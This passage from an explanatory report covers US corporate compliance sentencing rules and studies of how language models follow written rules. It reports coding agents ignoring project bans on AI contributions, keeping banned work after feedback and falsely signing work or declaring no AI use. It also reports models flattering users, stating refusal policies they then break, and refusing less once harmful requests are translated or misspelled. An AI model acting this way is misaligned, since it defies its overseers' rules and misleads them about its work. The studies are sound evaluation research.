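The court multiplies the base fine by a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which depend on the score, to get the range within which it normally sets the fine. For scores from 1 to 10, the minimum multiplier is the score divided by 5, and the maximum is twice the minimum. For a score of 0 or less, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.20.

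Suppose a company gained $10 million from a fraud, and that gain is the largest of the three amounts. The table shows what an effective programme would save it.

| Score without and with the programme | Range without it | Range with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | $16–32 million | $10–20 million | 37.5% |
| 5 and 2 | $10–20 million | $4–8 million | 60% |
| 3 and 0 | $6–12 million | $0.5–2 million | 83–92% |

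If the final score is at least 1, the programme lowers the range by the fraction 3/*s*, where *s* is the score without the programme. This fraction is the discount *d* in the earlier model of a useless programme's value. The 60% mentioned there applies to a company with a score of 5, but a company that also cooperates with investigators can save a larger share.

The 2026 amendments, effective 1 November, adjust the table of base fines for inflation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) does not list the multipliers among the changes, so a $10 million base fine still produces the ranges above.

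### What removes the reduction

A company loses the reduction if it learns of the crime and unreasonably delays reporting it. It also normally loses the reduction if a senior executive, or anyone who ran the compliance programme, took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. If the person involved was a less senior manager, or a senior executive in an organisation with fewer than 200 employees, the programme is presumed to have been ineffective, but the company can try to rebut that presumption.

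People are wilfully ignorant if they know of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, but don't investigate. The rule therefore covers Laufer's incurious executives, though it is harder to apply if they also avoid learning of the warning signs.

These conditions make a drop from 8 to 5 unusual. A company with 500 employees reaches a score of 8 if a senior executive took part in the crime, but the executive's involvement normally disqualifies the company from the reduction, so the range stays at $16–32 million. The company could also reach 8 by obstructing the investigation. Obstruction doesn't automatically disqualify it, but gives the judge a good reason to doubt that the company promotes respect for the law. The reduction is easier to obtain when a junior employee acted alone and the score is still 5.

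### The amendments of 2004 and 2010

The Commission has twice tried to make the reward depend more on substance. Its thirty-year review, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), describes both attempts. In 2002 Congress ordered the Commission to check that Chapter Eight was enough to deter and punish corporate crime. A 15-person advisory group already working on the chapter recommended more guidance on what made a programme effective.

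The 2004 amendment moved the criteria from the commentary into a separate guideline. It defined the board's duties more precisely, required training for senior people as well as other employees, and added the duty to promote an ethical culture. For smaller organisations, it replaced an automatic bar on the reduction with the presumption described above. The culture requirement addresses the risk that managers ignore a well-written programme, but culture is hard for a judge to observe. A company can offer survey results and speeches by its chief executive as evidence, and both cost little to produce.

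The 2010 amendment used a more concrete test. A company can now receive the reduction even if a senior executive was involved, provided that it meets four conditions:

- the person who runs the programme reports directly to the board or one of its committees;
- the programme detected the crime before outsiders did or were reasonably likely to;
- the company promptly reported it to the authorities;
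- nobody who ran the programme was involved.

Two of these conditions concern what the programme and the company did about a particular crime, much as Krawiec proposed. A cosmetic programme would struggle to meet them, because it would have to find a senior executive's crime and the company would have to report him.

The exception can save a company a lot of money, though most of the saving comes from reporting the crime. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has a score of 10 because a senior executive took part. With a $10 million base fine, its range is $20–40 million. Reporting the crime, cooperating and accepting responsibility lower the range to $10–20 million, and the programme lowers it further to $4–8 million.

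### Thirteen reductions in 34 years

Courts have hardly ever granted the reduction. Grilli and colleagues found 11 cases among the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives more recent figures in *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*, which covers 2025, and in its charts for 2022 to 2024.

| Fiscal years | Organisations sentenced | Fine formula applied | Reductions for a programme |
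|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2021 | 4,946 | 2,421 | 11 |
| 2022 | 99 | 35 | 0 |
| 2023 | 113 | 45 | 1 |
| 2024 | 80 | 31 | 0 |
| 2025 | 110 | 36 | 1 |
| Total | 5,348 | 2,568 | 13 |

The third column is the better basis for a percentage because about half of the organisations had no chance of the reduction. Judges don't use the formula for environmental crimes and some others, or when a company plainly can't pay. On that basis, 13 of 2,568 organisations, or about 0.5%, received the reduction.

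Grilli and colleagues report that 89.6% of the organisations had no programme and that 398, or 10.4%, had one of some kind. These figures imply a total of about 3,830, so the Commission evidently lacked this information for more than a thousand organisations. If the formula applied to about half of the 398, as it did to organisations in general, courts granted the reduction to roughly one in eighteen of those it applied to.

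The successful cases show little about what judges consider effective. At least six of the 11 organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and seven had received extra points because people with authority were involved in the crime or tolerated it. The presentence reports, which court officers prepare for the judge, didn't describe the programmes in enough detail for Grilli and colleagues to tell how they met the requirements. None of the 11 organisations had reported its own crime, so none could have used the exception that the Commission created in 2010.

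### Why the number is so low

Courts granted the reduction to few of the organisations that had a programme. Judges may have recognised that some programmes existed only on paper, but the conditions for the reduction could produce the same result without any judge examining a programme's quality. Among organisations sentenced under the formula, 58.3% received extra points because people with authority were involved in the offence or tolerated it, and many of these organisations would have faced a bar or a presumption against the reduction. Most organisations also plead guilty, so some may have agreed not to claim it.

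Another possibility is that companies ignore the incentive because they have so little chance of receiving the reward. This is plausible for small firms, whose owners may never have heard of section 8B2.1. About 70% of the organisations sentenced over the thirty years had fewer than 50 employees. Larger companies did make changes. According to a newspaper report that Grilli and colleagues cite, the number of companies with an ethics officer rose from about 200 to more than 500 between 1992 and 1998, and the guidelines were one of the main reasons. But these companies may have appointed the officers without reducing crime.

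Grilli and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the authorities use other remedies against companies with effective programmes, so these companies never reach sentencing. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, or they can make a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, in which the company accepts conditions and avoids a conviction if it meets them. An article on JD Supra says that most large global companies resolve their cases this way, and that there are 20 to 30 deferred prosecution agreements a year.

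The sentencing figures can't confirm this, because they could be the same whether effective programmes were common or rare among offending companies. Suppose 1,000 companies commit crimes and 200 of them have effective programmes. If prosecutors take 1% of those 200 to court and half of the other 800, courts will sentence 2 companies with effective programmes and 400 without, so about 0.5% will earn the reduction. Now suppose only 4 of 800 offending companies have effective programmes, and prosecutors take half of each group to court. Courts will sentence 2 companies with effective programmes and 398 without, which is again 0.5%.

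Some figures also fit the third explanation poorly. In fiscal year 2021, 58% of the organisations sentenced had a compliance programme, so having one did not prevent their conviction, although the programmes may have been bad. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that 19% of those sentenced in 2025 had at least 1,000 employees, so large companies don't always avoid conviction either.

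According to the same document, the Commission collects no data on non-prosecution or deferred prosecution agreements. To find out whether good programmes keep companies out of court, a researcher would need a record of every corporate investigation, including those that ended without charges. Somebody who didn't know the outcomes would then have to grade each company's programme as it stood at the time of the crime. If prosecutors were more lenient towards companies with better programmes, after allowing for company size, the seriousness of the crime and whether the company reported it, that would support the third explanation. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has described individual agreements, including one with Uber over a data breach that the company concealed. A list of such agreements would supply outcomes, but the programmes would still need grading.

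It would be easier to test whether courts recognise paper programmes if the Commission recorded why each organisation with a programme didn't receive the reduction. The judge may have found the programme inadequate, a manager's involvement may have ruled out the reduction, the company may have reported the offence too late, or nobody may have asked for the reduction. The Commission's current annual table has only two categories, an effective programme and no programme, so it doesn't separate inadequate programmes from missing ones.

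The formula for fines excludes environmental crimes, and this exclusion could help show whether the incentive affects what companies do. If companies adopt compliance programmes to reduce their fines, those that mainly risk prosecution for fraud should invest more in them than similar companies that mainly risk prosecution for pollution. Prosecutors consider programmes in both kinds of case, so a difference would suggest that the formula itself matters. Researchers would have to account for the fact that environmental regulators also reward self-policing.

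### How prosecutors judge a programme

For many companies, the prosecutor's decision whether to charge matters more than the judge's sentence. Since 1999 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when making that decision. The current guidance is the Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which prosecutors also use when negotiating pleas and other agreements. The Department first issued it in 2017 and has revised it several times.

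The three main questions prosecutors ask under the guidance are whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The second is largely about whether the people who run the programme have enough money, staff and authority. Prosecutors can draw on the same features as section 8B2.1 to answer these questions, but the third explicitly separates a programme's features from its results.

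In September 2024 the Department added questions about artificial intelligence. Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* reports that prosecutors will look at how companies manage the risks of new technology "both in their business and in their compliance programs". Their questions include whether a company tests and monitors its AI to check that it works as intended, what standard of human decision-making it compares the AI with, and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions. A company can't answer these questions just by producing a policy on responsible AI.

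The 2024 version was still in use in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* (2026), but the reward changed. On 10 March 2026 the Department released its first enforcement policy for all corporate crime except antitrust violations, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that prosecutors will now decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates and promptly remedies it, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply.

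The policy may explain why nobody seems to use the 2010 exception. A company has to report its crime promptly to qualify for the exception, and a company that does so now has a good chance of never going to court. The policy is too recent to explain the earlier years, although the Department had similar, narrower policies before.

Prosecutors and judges also assess programmes at different times. Under Chapter Eight, a company gets the reduction only if its programme was in place when the crime occurred. Prosecutors consider the programme both as it was then and as it is when they decide on charges, and they give credit for improvements. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) lists an effective programme among the things the Department expects from a company that is putting matters right. Credit for improvements encourages companies to fix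 their programmes after a crime, but it also lets them put off the expense. A company with a 10% chance of a violation each year may prefer to wait and pay for a good programme only when it needs one. The need to disclose misconduct voluntarily limits this strategy, because a company with no monitoring may not learn of a crime before the authorities do. Because prosecutors credit later improvements, a lenient settlement doesn't prove that a company had a good programme when the crime took place, which further weakens the view that prosecutors spare companies with good programmes.

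### The three questions applied to an AI framework

The Justice Department's questions would also work for an AI framework that has nothing to do with crime. A clinic with an AI appointment assistant could answer them as follows.

| Question | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the framework well designed? | A list of the assistant's likely mistakes, with a rule or check for each | A statement that the clinic values safety |
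| Does the clinic apply it in earnest? | A nurse with time to read transcripts and the power to switch the assistant off | A nurse's name on a form |
| Does it work in practice? | Fewer harmful replies in comparable samples from before and after | A count of the rules in the system prompt |

An author can answer the question about design by writing a better prompt, but the answer to the question about good faith depends on the clinic's budget and staff. To answer the last question, whether the framework works in practice, the clinic needs to examine what the assistant tells patients. A framework could do well on the first two questions and still fail the third, as Bandara's did when an agent didn't refer a $45,000 order to a manager.

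The Justice Department sets no pass mark for compliance programmes, and its prosecutors normally start asking about them after something has gone wrong. Under Chapter Eight, one failure doesn't prove a programme ineffective, which is also a reasonable principle for AI. If the clinic's assistant gives improper dosage advice once in 2,000 replies, the framework may still have prevented nineteen others.

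## Which written rules language models follow

A language model can follow one rule in a prompt nearly every time and ignore another, so an overall adherence rate is a poor guide to whether a particular framework works. In several recent studies that score rules separately, adherence depends on what a rule requires, how many other rules come with it and how long the conversation has lasted. Only some of these studies also measure how the model behaves without the rule.

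### Reply length, praise and challenge

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) checked how well a chatbot followed its system prompt. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers in a randomised trial. The trial team ran it twice in 2025, first with students and then with a national sample, and rewrote the prompt in between. This let Nepal and colleagues compare two sets of instructions for the same model across 17,930 turns of conversation.

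Two people coded a sample of turns for moves such as asking a question, praising the participant or raising a doubt. The researchers then tested several language models on the turns where both people agreed. The models that matched the human codes closely enough coded the remaining turns. The table lists each instruction and the share of the chatbot's turns that showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Students | National sample |
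|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences | "Avoid providing long responses": 24% | "1–2 sentences": 72% |
| Praise or approval | Do not overdo it: 84% | Do not be overly agreeable: 52% |
| Challenge | No instruction: 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions: 1.2% |
| Several questions in one turn | Ask only one at a time: 39% | Ask open-ended questions: 42% |

Most replies kept to the length limit, which is a countable rule. Another 20% ran to three sentences, so most violations were small. The instruction to challenge participants, a dispositional rule, seems to have had no effect. More than half of the national sample finished all four activities without being challenged. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but even if the model that did the coding missed half of the challenges, the true rate would be only about 2.4%.

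Praise is harder to interpret. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed no rule about manner, and it praised participants in half of its turns, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" don't count. The praise also looked automatic, which the prompt had specifically forbidden, because its rate stayed between 48% and 57% whether participants were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a minimal answer. Yet praise was 32 percentage points less common under the firmer wording. If the wording caused that drop, the rule changed the chatbot's behaviour a good deal but still fell far short of its aim. However, the participants also differed between the two wordings, and perhaps students attract more praise.

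The chatbot also failed to follow some rules that could be checked by counting. The first prompt limited it to one question at a time, but it asked for several answers in about 40% of turns under either prompt. The first prompt also required at least fifteen responses from the participant in each session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number. The software did not count the questions. The task also encouraged the chatbot to ask several at once, since one activity called for three concrete steps with four details each, and the chatbot often combined its questions there.

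A rule can do harm even when a model follows it. The activities required the chatbot to obtain a decision at each stage, and it pressed for one, usually asking again when a participant hesitated. Participants who received more of these demands ended the study with more doubts about their career plans, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubts. The demands may not have caused the doubts, because indecisive people may attract more demands. The chatbot broke the rules by praising participants, but the amount of praise did not predict any outcome.

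### Describing a behaviour instead of a trait

Nepal and colleagues recommend rewriting rules about a model's manner so that someone can check whether it follows them. For example, a prompt could replace "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one praising phrase per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. They didn't test the new wording, and they suspect that no wording would have made GPT-4o challenge people. To provide that challenge, they suggest adding a second model whose only job is to raise one counterpoint per session.

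Some evidence suggests that describing a behaviour works better than naming a trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a test of prompts designed to make a model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. With no such prompt, the model abandoned its answer in 22.6% of cases when someone disputed it. A prompt telling the model that it changes its answer to match the other person's suggestion raised the figure to 38.6%. A prompt calling the model "extremely sycophantic" changed the figure by only 0.8 points. The comparison favours the prompt describing a behaviour, because the researchers had selected it from twelve candidates. It may also be easier to make a model yield than to make it stand firm.

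Instructions meant to improve a model's behavior have had modest results. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on questions in which the user stated a false belief. An instruction against sycophancy cut the rate at which right answers turned into wrong ones by at most 6.5 percentage points. When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, the instruction also turned correct answers into expressions of uncertainty, at rates of 21.8% for DeepSeek and 20.9% for Doubao. A clinic that tells its assistant to be candid about what it doesn't know could similarly make it express uncertainty about facts it would otherwise get right, such as the opening hours.

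People who write such rules for themselves sometimes report that the rules work. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who had told a chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning and wrote that it now "provides pushback". That may well be true, but a user who sees one conversation at a time can't easily tell how often the chatbot would have disagreed without the instruction.

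### Adding a step and holding back

Many open-source projects, which let anyone propose changes to their code, receive so much AI-written work that they now have rules about it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether coding agents obey these rules. The study gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 projects, most of them simple defects to fix. Each issue came from a project with one of four rules: disclose the use of AI, run certain checks before submitting, leave a particular step to a person, or don't submit AI-written work at all. The first two are added-step rules, and the other two are restraint rules.

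In 347 runs where the software had not already loaded the relevant policy, the agents opened the file that contained it only 12 times. In 242 of the 248 violations the researchers recorded among unaided runs, the agent never opened the policy. A project's AI policy can therefore be excellent and still have no effect on agents because it sits in a file they don't read.

To find out whether agents had missed the rule or ignored it, Yang and colleagues repeated the runs with the rule quoted in AGENTS.md, which the agents' software loads automatically. In another condition, they let the agent finish unaided. If it had broken the rule, they then sent one message that named the exact clause and asked it to fix the submission. The table gives the share of runs that complied.

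| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use: unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| After feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run the checks: unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| After feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Submit no AI work: unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
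| Rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| After feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |

Quoting the disclosure rule raised compliance by 36 to 43 percentage points for three of the agents, but not for DeepSeek's. This is good evidence that a written rule can change what an agent does. When the ban was quoted, three agents still never refused, while GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. The abstract's claim that agents never refuse under any condition is therefore inconsistent with the paper's own figures, though refusals were rare. Each figure comes from about 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little, and an agent with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6% could still refuse in none of 30.

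Yang and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because agents will extend their work but not undo it. Their results on the required checks only partly fit this explanation. Running a test is an added step, yet quoting the rule that requires the checks made no real difference to any agent. GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 92% of runs with or without the rule, so it was already running them by default. An auditor who looked only at the runs with the rule would wrongly credit the rule for the checks.

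Feedback worked much better than quotation for the added steps. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in one of 25 unaided runs and in all 27 runs where it received a message about them. The messages came from a judge that could see the whole record of the run, so a team that built its own checker would probably do somewhat worse. The experiment also didn't test giving the agent a second try without feedback, although simply asking for another try achieved little in Yuan's tests of repaired answers.

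The disclosure figures also don't show that some compliance was cosmetic. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek's agent sometimes disclosed the use of AI but signed the work as "Claude", the name of a competitor's model. Agents sometimes ticked a box declaring that they had used no AI. A check that searched only for a disclosure would have passed the false signatures. The software already has the name of the model it is running, so it could add the correct name itself.

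Even when feedback cited the ban and asked GPT-5.5 to withdraw its contribution, it kept the contribution in all 30 cases. The agent may have put the user's request for a fix ahead of a ban that came from somebody else. A clinic's ban on dosage advice has more authority because it comes from the developer, whose instructions take priority over the patient's. An assistant that refuses to recommend a dose can also still book the appointment, whereas an agent that obeys a ban on AI contributions has nothing to deliver. The result therefore doesn't show that every restraint rule will fail as badly.

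The fourth rule, to leave a step to a person, did no better. No agent followed it unaided in 37 runs, and only three runs complied after feedback, all by DeepSeek's agent. Bandara's supply-chain agents, which had to consult their rules before each action and could choose to escalate, missed only one of 20 escalations. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this procedure caused the better result, but they suggest that a model is more likely to follow a rule to hand work to a person if it receives the rule before starting and if handing over counts as completing the task.

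### Rules files in real projects

Experiments can test only a few rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead examines rules that developers wrote for their own use. It covers 621 versions of rules files for GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and 6,541 commits that these agents made in 268 projects.

A language model first extracted 14,902 possible instructions. Of these, 6,552 were explicit and told the agent to do something concrete that would leave evidence in the project's files. This excluded instructions such as "Run the linter", because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. Another model wrote a checking script for each remaining instruction, and the researchers' automatic tests accepted scripts for 4,123 of them. Only 2,053 of those instructions applied to at least one commit, so the final figures cover 14% of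 the possible instructions first extracted.

Agents followed 54.4% of these 2,053 instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some but not all. Small samples explain some of this, since half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and the 540 with exactly one could not have a mixed record. But if agents had an independent 60% chance of following any instruction in any commit, an instruction with three commits would have a mixed record 72% of the time. Even among instructions with at least five commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

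Measurement errors could also produce such a split, because a faulty script makes the same mistake on every commit. When the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) tested the instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example in the rules file as a requirement, so an agent that obeyed the actual rule would fail. The scripts also read whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed, so an agent could fail every time it touched a file in which a person had broken a naming rule years earlier. Other scripts were too lenient and reported compliance unless they found a violation. The first two problems understate compliance and the third overstates it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

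Even with perfect scripts, the study couldn't show that the files caused the compliance, as Voria and colleagues acknowledge, because they never saw what the agents would have done without each instruction. If a project already indents its code with two spaces, an agent will probably copy the style whether or not a rule requires it. Suppose an agent always follows 54 of the 100 rules in a file. The file would account for four of those if the agent would have followed the other 50 anyway, and for 44 if it would have followed only 10 anyway, but this kind of data would show 54% compliance in both cases.

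Without a baseline, a compliance rate can also hide a rule's benefit. Developers often add a rule after an agent makes a mistake, so a rules file may mostly cover things the agent tends to get wrong. An agent that follows such a rule half the time has improved if it made the mistake every time before.

The comparisons between agents have a similar weakness. Copilot followed its instructions 66.0% of the time on average, against 52.2% for Claude Code, but the two sets of files asked for different things. Agents followed rules about how to write code more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), so an agent whose files contained more coding rules would score higher even if it were no better at following instructions.

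### Eighty rules at once

Adding a rule takes a minute and makes a framework look more thorough, but it can also make a model less likely to follow every rule. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it will follow all *n* rules with probability *pⁿ*. At 97% per rule, the clinic's assistant would follow all five of its rules in 86% of replies. With 80 rules, it would follow them all in less than 9% of replies.

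In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured this directly by asking five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 countable rules. Five of the rules were the same each time, such as a word limit, an exact closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for every number of rules, and a program checked each essay. The table gives the share of essays that broke no rule, alongside the formula's prediction.

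| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Formula at 97% per rule | 73.7% | 54.4% | 29.6% | 8.7% | 2.6% |

About four of the 800 essays were perfect at 80 rules, so Eliav is nearly right to describe the rate as zero for every model. No essays were perfect at 120 rules or more.

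The models did worse on longer lists than a constant success rate per rule would predict. Sonnet 5 kept all ten rules in 93.8% of its essays, which implies that it kept each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, about 60% of its essays would have been perfect with 80 rules. But its results imply a rate per rule of 98.6% with 20 rules and 96.5% with 40, so each additional rule seems to have made the others harder to keep. The decline is more striking because the easier word rules made up a growing share of the list as it got longer. The implied rates are approximate, because a model's failures may cluster in a few bad essays.

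Perfect compliance is a strict standard, because an essay that follows 79 of 80 rules still fails. All of Eliav's rules also applied to every essay, whereas most rules in a real prompt apply only sometimes. The clinic's handover rule, for example, applies when a patient mentions symptoms. The rules files that Voria and colleagues studied averaged 24 possible instructions each, but a given commit would have involved only some of them. The results are most relevant to frameworks whose rules apply to every answer, such as a long list of principles about tone, honesty and style.

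Better formatting didn't solve the problem. Eliav tried the same rules as a bulleted list with headings, plain lines, continuous prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Gemini Flash did much worse with prose and tables at 40 and 80 rules, but format made little difference to the other models. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message changed the average share of rules kept by up to 8.7 percentage points, but it helped two models and hurt two others. Eliav suggests redesigning the system at about 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules across several steps or adding an external check.

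### Long conversations

The same multiplication applies across replies. If an assistant follows a rule in 97% of its replies, and its failures are independent, 37% of 15-reply conversations will contain at least one violation. If the rule is about medicine doses, a single violation may be enough to cause harm.

Adherence can also fall as a conversation goes on. The career chatbot kept to its two-sentence limit in 82% of replies early in a session, but in only 62% after the fifteenth turn. A common hypothesis is that the model gives the system prompt less weight as the transcript after it grows. The chatbot's figures can't isolate this effect, because some activities were also more demanding than others.

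*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a widely cited 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models can depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) specifies that the experiment had LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues that found compliance declining with conversation length in several kinds of model. The effect therefore didn't disappear with LLaMA-2, though eight rounds is probably no longer a useful figure.

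Models told to adopt a particular style tend to drift back towards their usual one. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families with instructions to be sarcastic or cold. Over a long chat, the sarcastic models became less hostile, though Gemini 2.5 Flash changed less than the others, and the cold ones became warmer in all three families, with each model moving towards its default. A model would drift little from a rule that asks for something close to its default, but such a rule would also change its behaviour less.

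The obvious way to keep a model following an instruction is to repeat it. *DIAL* (2026) compared giving an instruction once, in the user's first message, with repeating it in every message. It also tested adjusting the model's internal values directly while the model wrote. When the instruction appeared only once, direct adjustment preserved the requested behaviour best. When it appeared in every message, combining repetition with adjustment worked best, which suggests that repetition alone left room for improvement. Most businesses that buy access to a commercial model can't adjust its internal values, but their software can easily repeat an instruction.

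A team that automated chemistry calculations with Claude Opus 5 found that performance often declined once the rules file passed about 150,000 characters (*Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, 2026). They moved the supporting detail into another file and made the agent re-read its instructions at each round of work, but they don't report how much this helped.

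Recent models still fail more often in longer conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested 16 models, including four from September 2026, for undesirable conduct such as a flattering tone. Grok-4.7 did best over whole conversations, but it still failed at least one check in 39% of them, compared with 32% when the researchers scored only its reply to an opening message. Part of that increase again comes from longer conversations offering more chances to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell several places in the ranking, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often as conversations continued. The benchmark doesn't test whether models obey a written rule, but it shows the behavior that a rule against flattery would have to overcome.

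### Asking a model about its own rules

A user who can't read thousands of transcripts might ask the assistant what it will and won't do. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. Mittal asked four models to state their policy on 45 categories of harmful or sensitive requests, then sent them requests from those categories in fresh conversations and compared the responses with the stated policies.

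| Model | Share of behaviour that matched the stated policy | Categories with no clear policy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.0% | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 0 |

In most mismatches, a model claimed to refuse every request of some kind and then complied with one. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, said that it always refused requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a post promoting Hinduism when Mittal asked for one. Rewording requests made refusals less common. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful requests in their original form, but only 23% after changes such as translation, dialect or misspelling.

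The method probably exaggerates the inconsistency. Mittal pressed the models for precise, testable commitments, and a model forced to choose between "refuse" and "comply" for a category as broad as religious proselytising may state a firmer policy than it would otherwise. DeepSeek-V3.1 also classified the stated policies, although it was one of the four models tested. GPT-4o repeated the classification and agreed in 86.7% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about o4-mini.

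Mittal studied policies that the models stated for themselves, not rules given to them, so her figures don't measure how well models follow a prompt. They do undermine frameworks that use the assistant's own account as evidence. When a clinic's assistant says it never discusses doses, it is generating a likely answer to a question about its policy, and it could still tell a patient how many tablets to take.

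### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and all four of Mittal's models are from 2025 or earlier. The coding agents in Yang's experiment are more recent, but they came out before OpenAI's GPT-6 series. The exact percentages will become outdated sooner than the methods, and Nepal and colleagues call their findings "a dated baseline".

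Language models have clearly improved at handling conflicts between a system prompt and a user. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on conflicts where the system prompt should take priority.

| Model | No reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% |
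| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% |

Reasoning here means the model writes out its thoughts before it answers. The hint, a short addition to the system prompt, told the model to think about how the two sets of instructions relate and to put the system prompt first if they conflict. It added 20 percentage points for the newest and largest model, one of the clearest cases of a written instruction changing what a model does. The same hint had no effect on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model that Microsoft had trained mainly for mathematics, so an instruction that works well in one product may be useless in another.

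GPT-4o answers without this kind of reasoning, so a current model might well follow the career chatbot's prompt more closely. Nepal and colleagues still expect models to follow countable rules better than rules about manner, because developers train and test them largely on things a program can score. That is plausible, but developers could use language models to grade manner during training, which would narrow the gap. Settling the question would require repeating the audit on a newer model.

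The agents' failure to find policy files may be the easiest problem to fix, since the surrounding software can be built to load them automatically. Their failure to withdraw banned work may last longer. When both models ran unaided in the same software, GPT-5.5, the stronger model, ran the required checks in 92% of cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%. But GPT-5.5 withdrew its banned contributions in none of 30 cases, while GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two. A team that upgrades its model can't assume that compliance will improve for every kind of rule.

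## What compliance vendors and their certificates verify

Few clinics have time to run experiments like these, and many will pay a vendor to handle compliance instead. Some vendors test what the AI does, while others work only on the records about it. A buyer can't tell which service they are getting from the word "governance" on an invoice.

### Five kinds of product

| Product | What the vendor supplies | What it touches | At the clinic |
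|---|---|---|---|
| Policy templates | Ready-written policies, lists of risks and meeting minutes | Records | A policy that nurses handle symptoms |
| Evidence collection | Software that gathers settings, screenshots and training records | Records, and the systems around the AI | Proof that only two people can edit the system prompt |
| Risk scoring | A grade, usually worked out from a questionnaire | Mostly records | "Low risk", because the manager wrote that the assistant gives no medical advice |
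| Monitoring | Software that reads the AI's inputs, answers or actions | The AI system | An alert when a reply contains a dose |
| Certification | An outsider's report or certificate against a standard | Depends on the standard | A badge for the website |

One vendor may sell several of these services together. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, offers risk assessments, monitoring of agents and hands-on tests of AI systems, according to Accounting Today's *Tech news*.

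Evidence collection is more informative than a template, because software with access to the clinic's hosting account can check who is able to edit the prompt, while a template records only what the manager agreed to. A risk score is based on the manager's answers, so if the manager is wrong about whether the assistant gives medical advice, the clinic gets a precise score that doesn't apply to its actual assistant.

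### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

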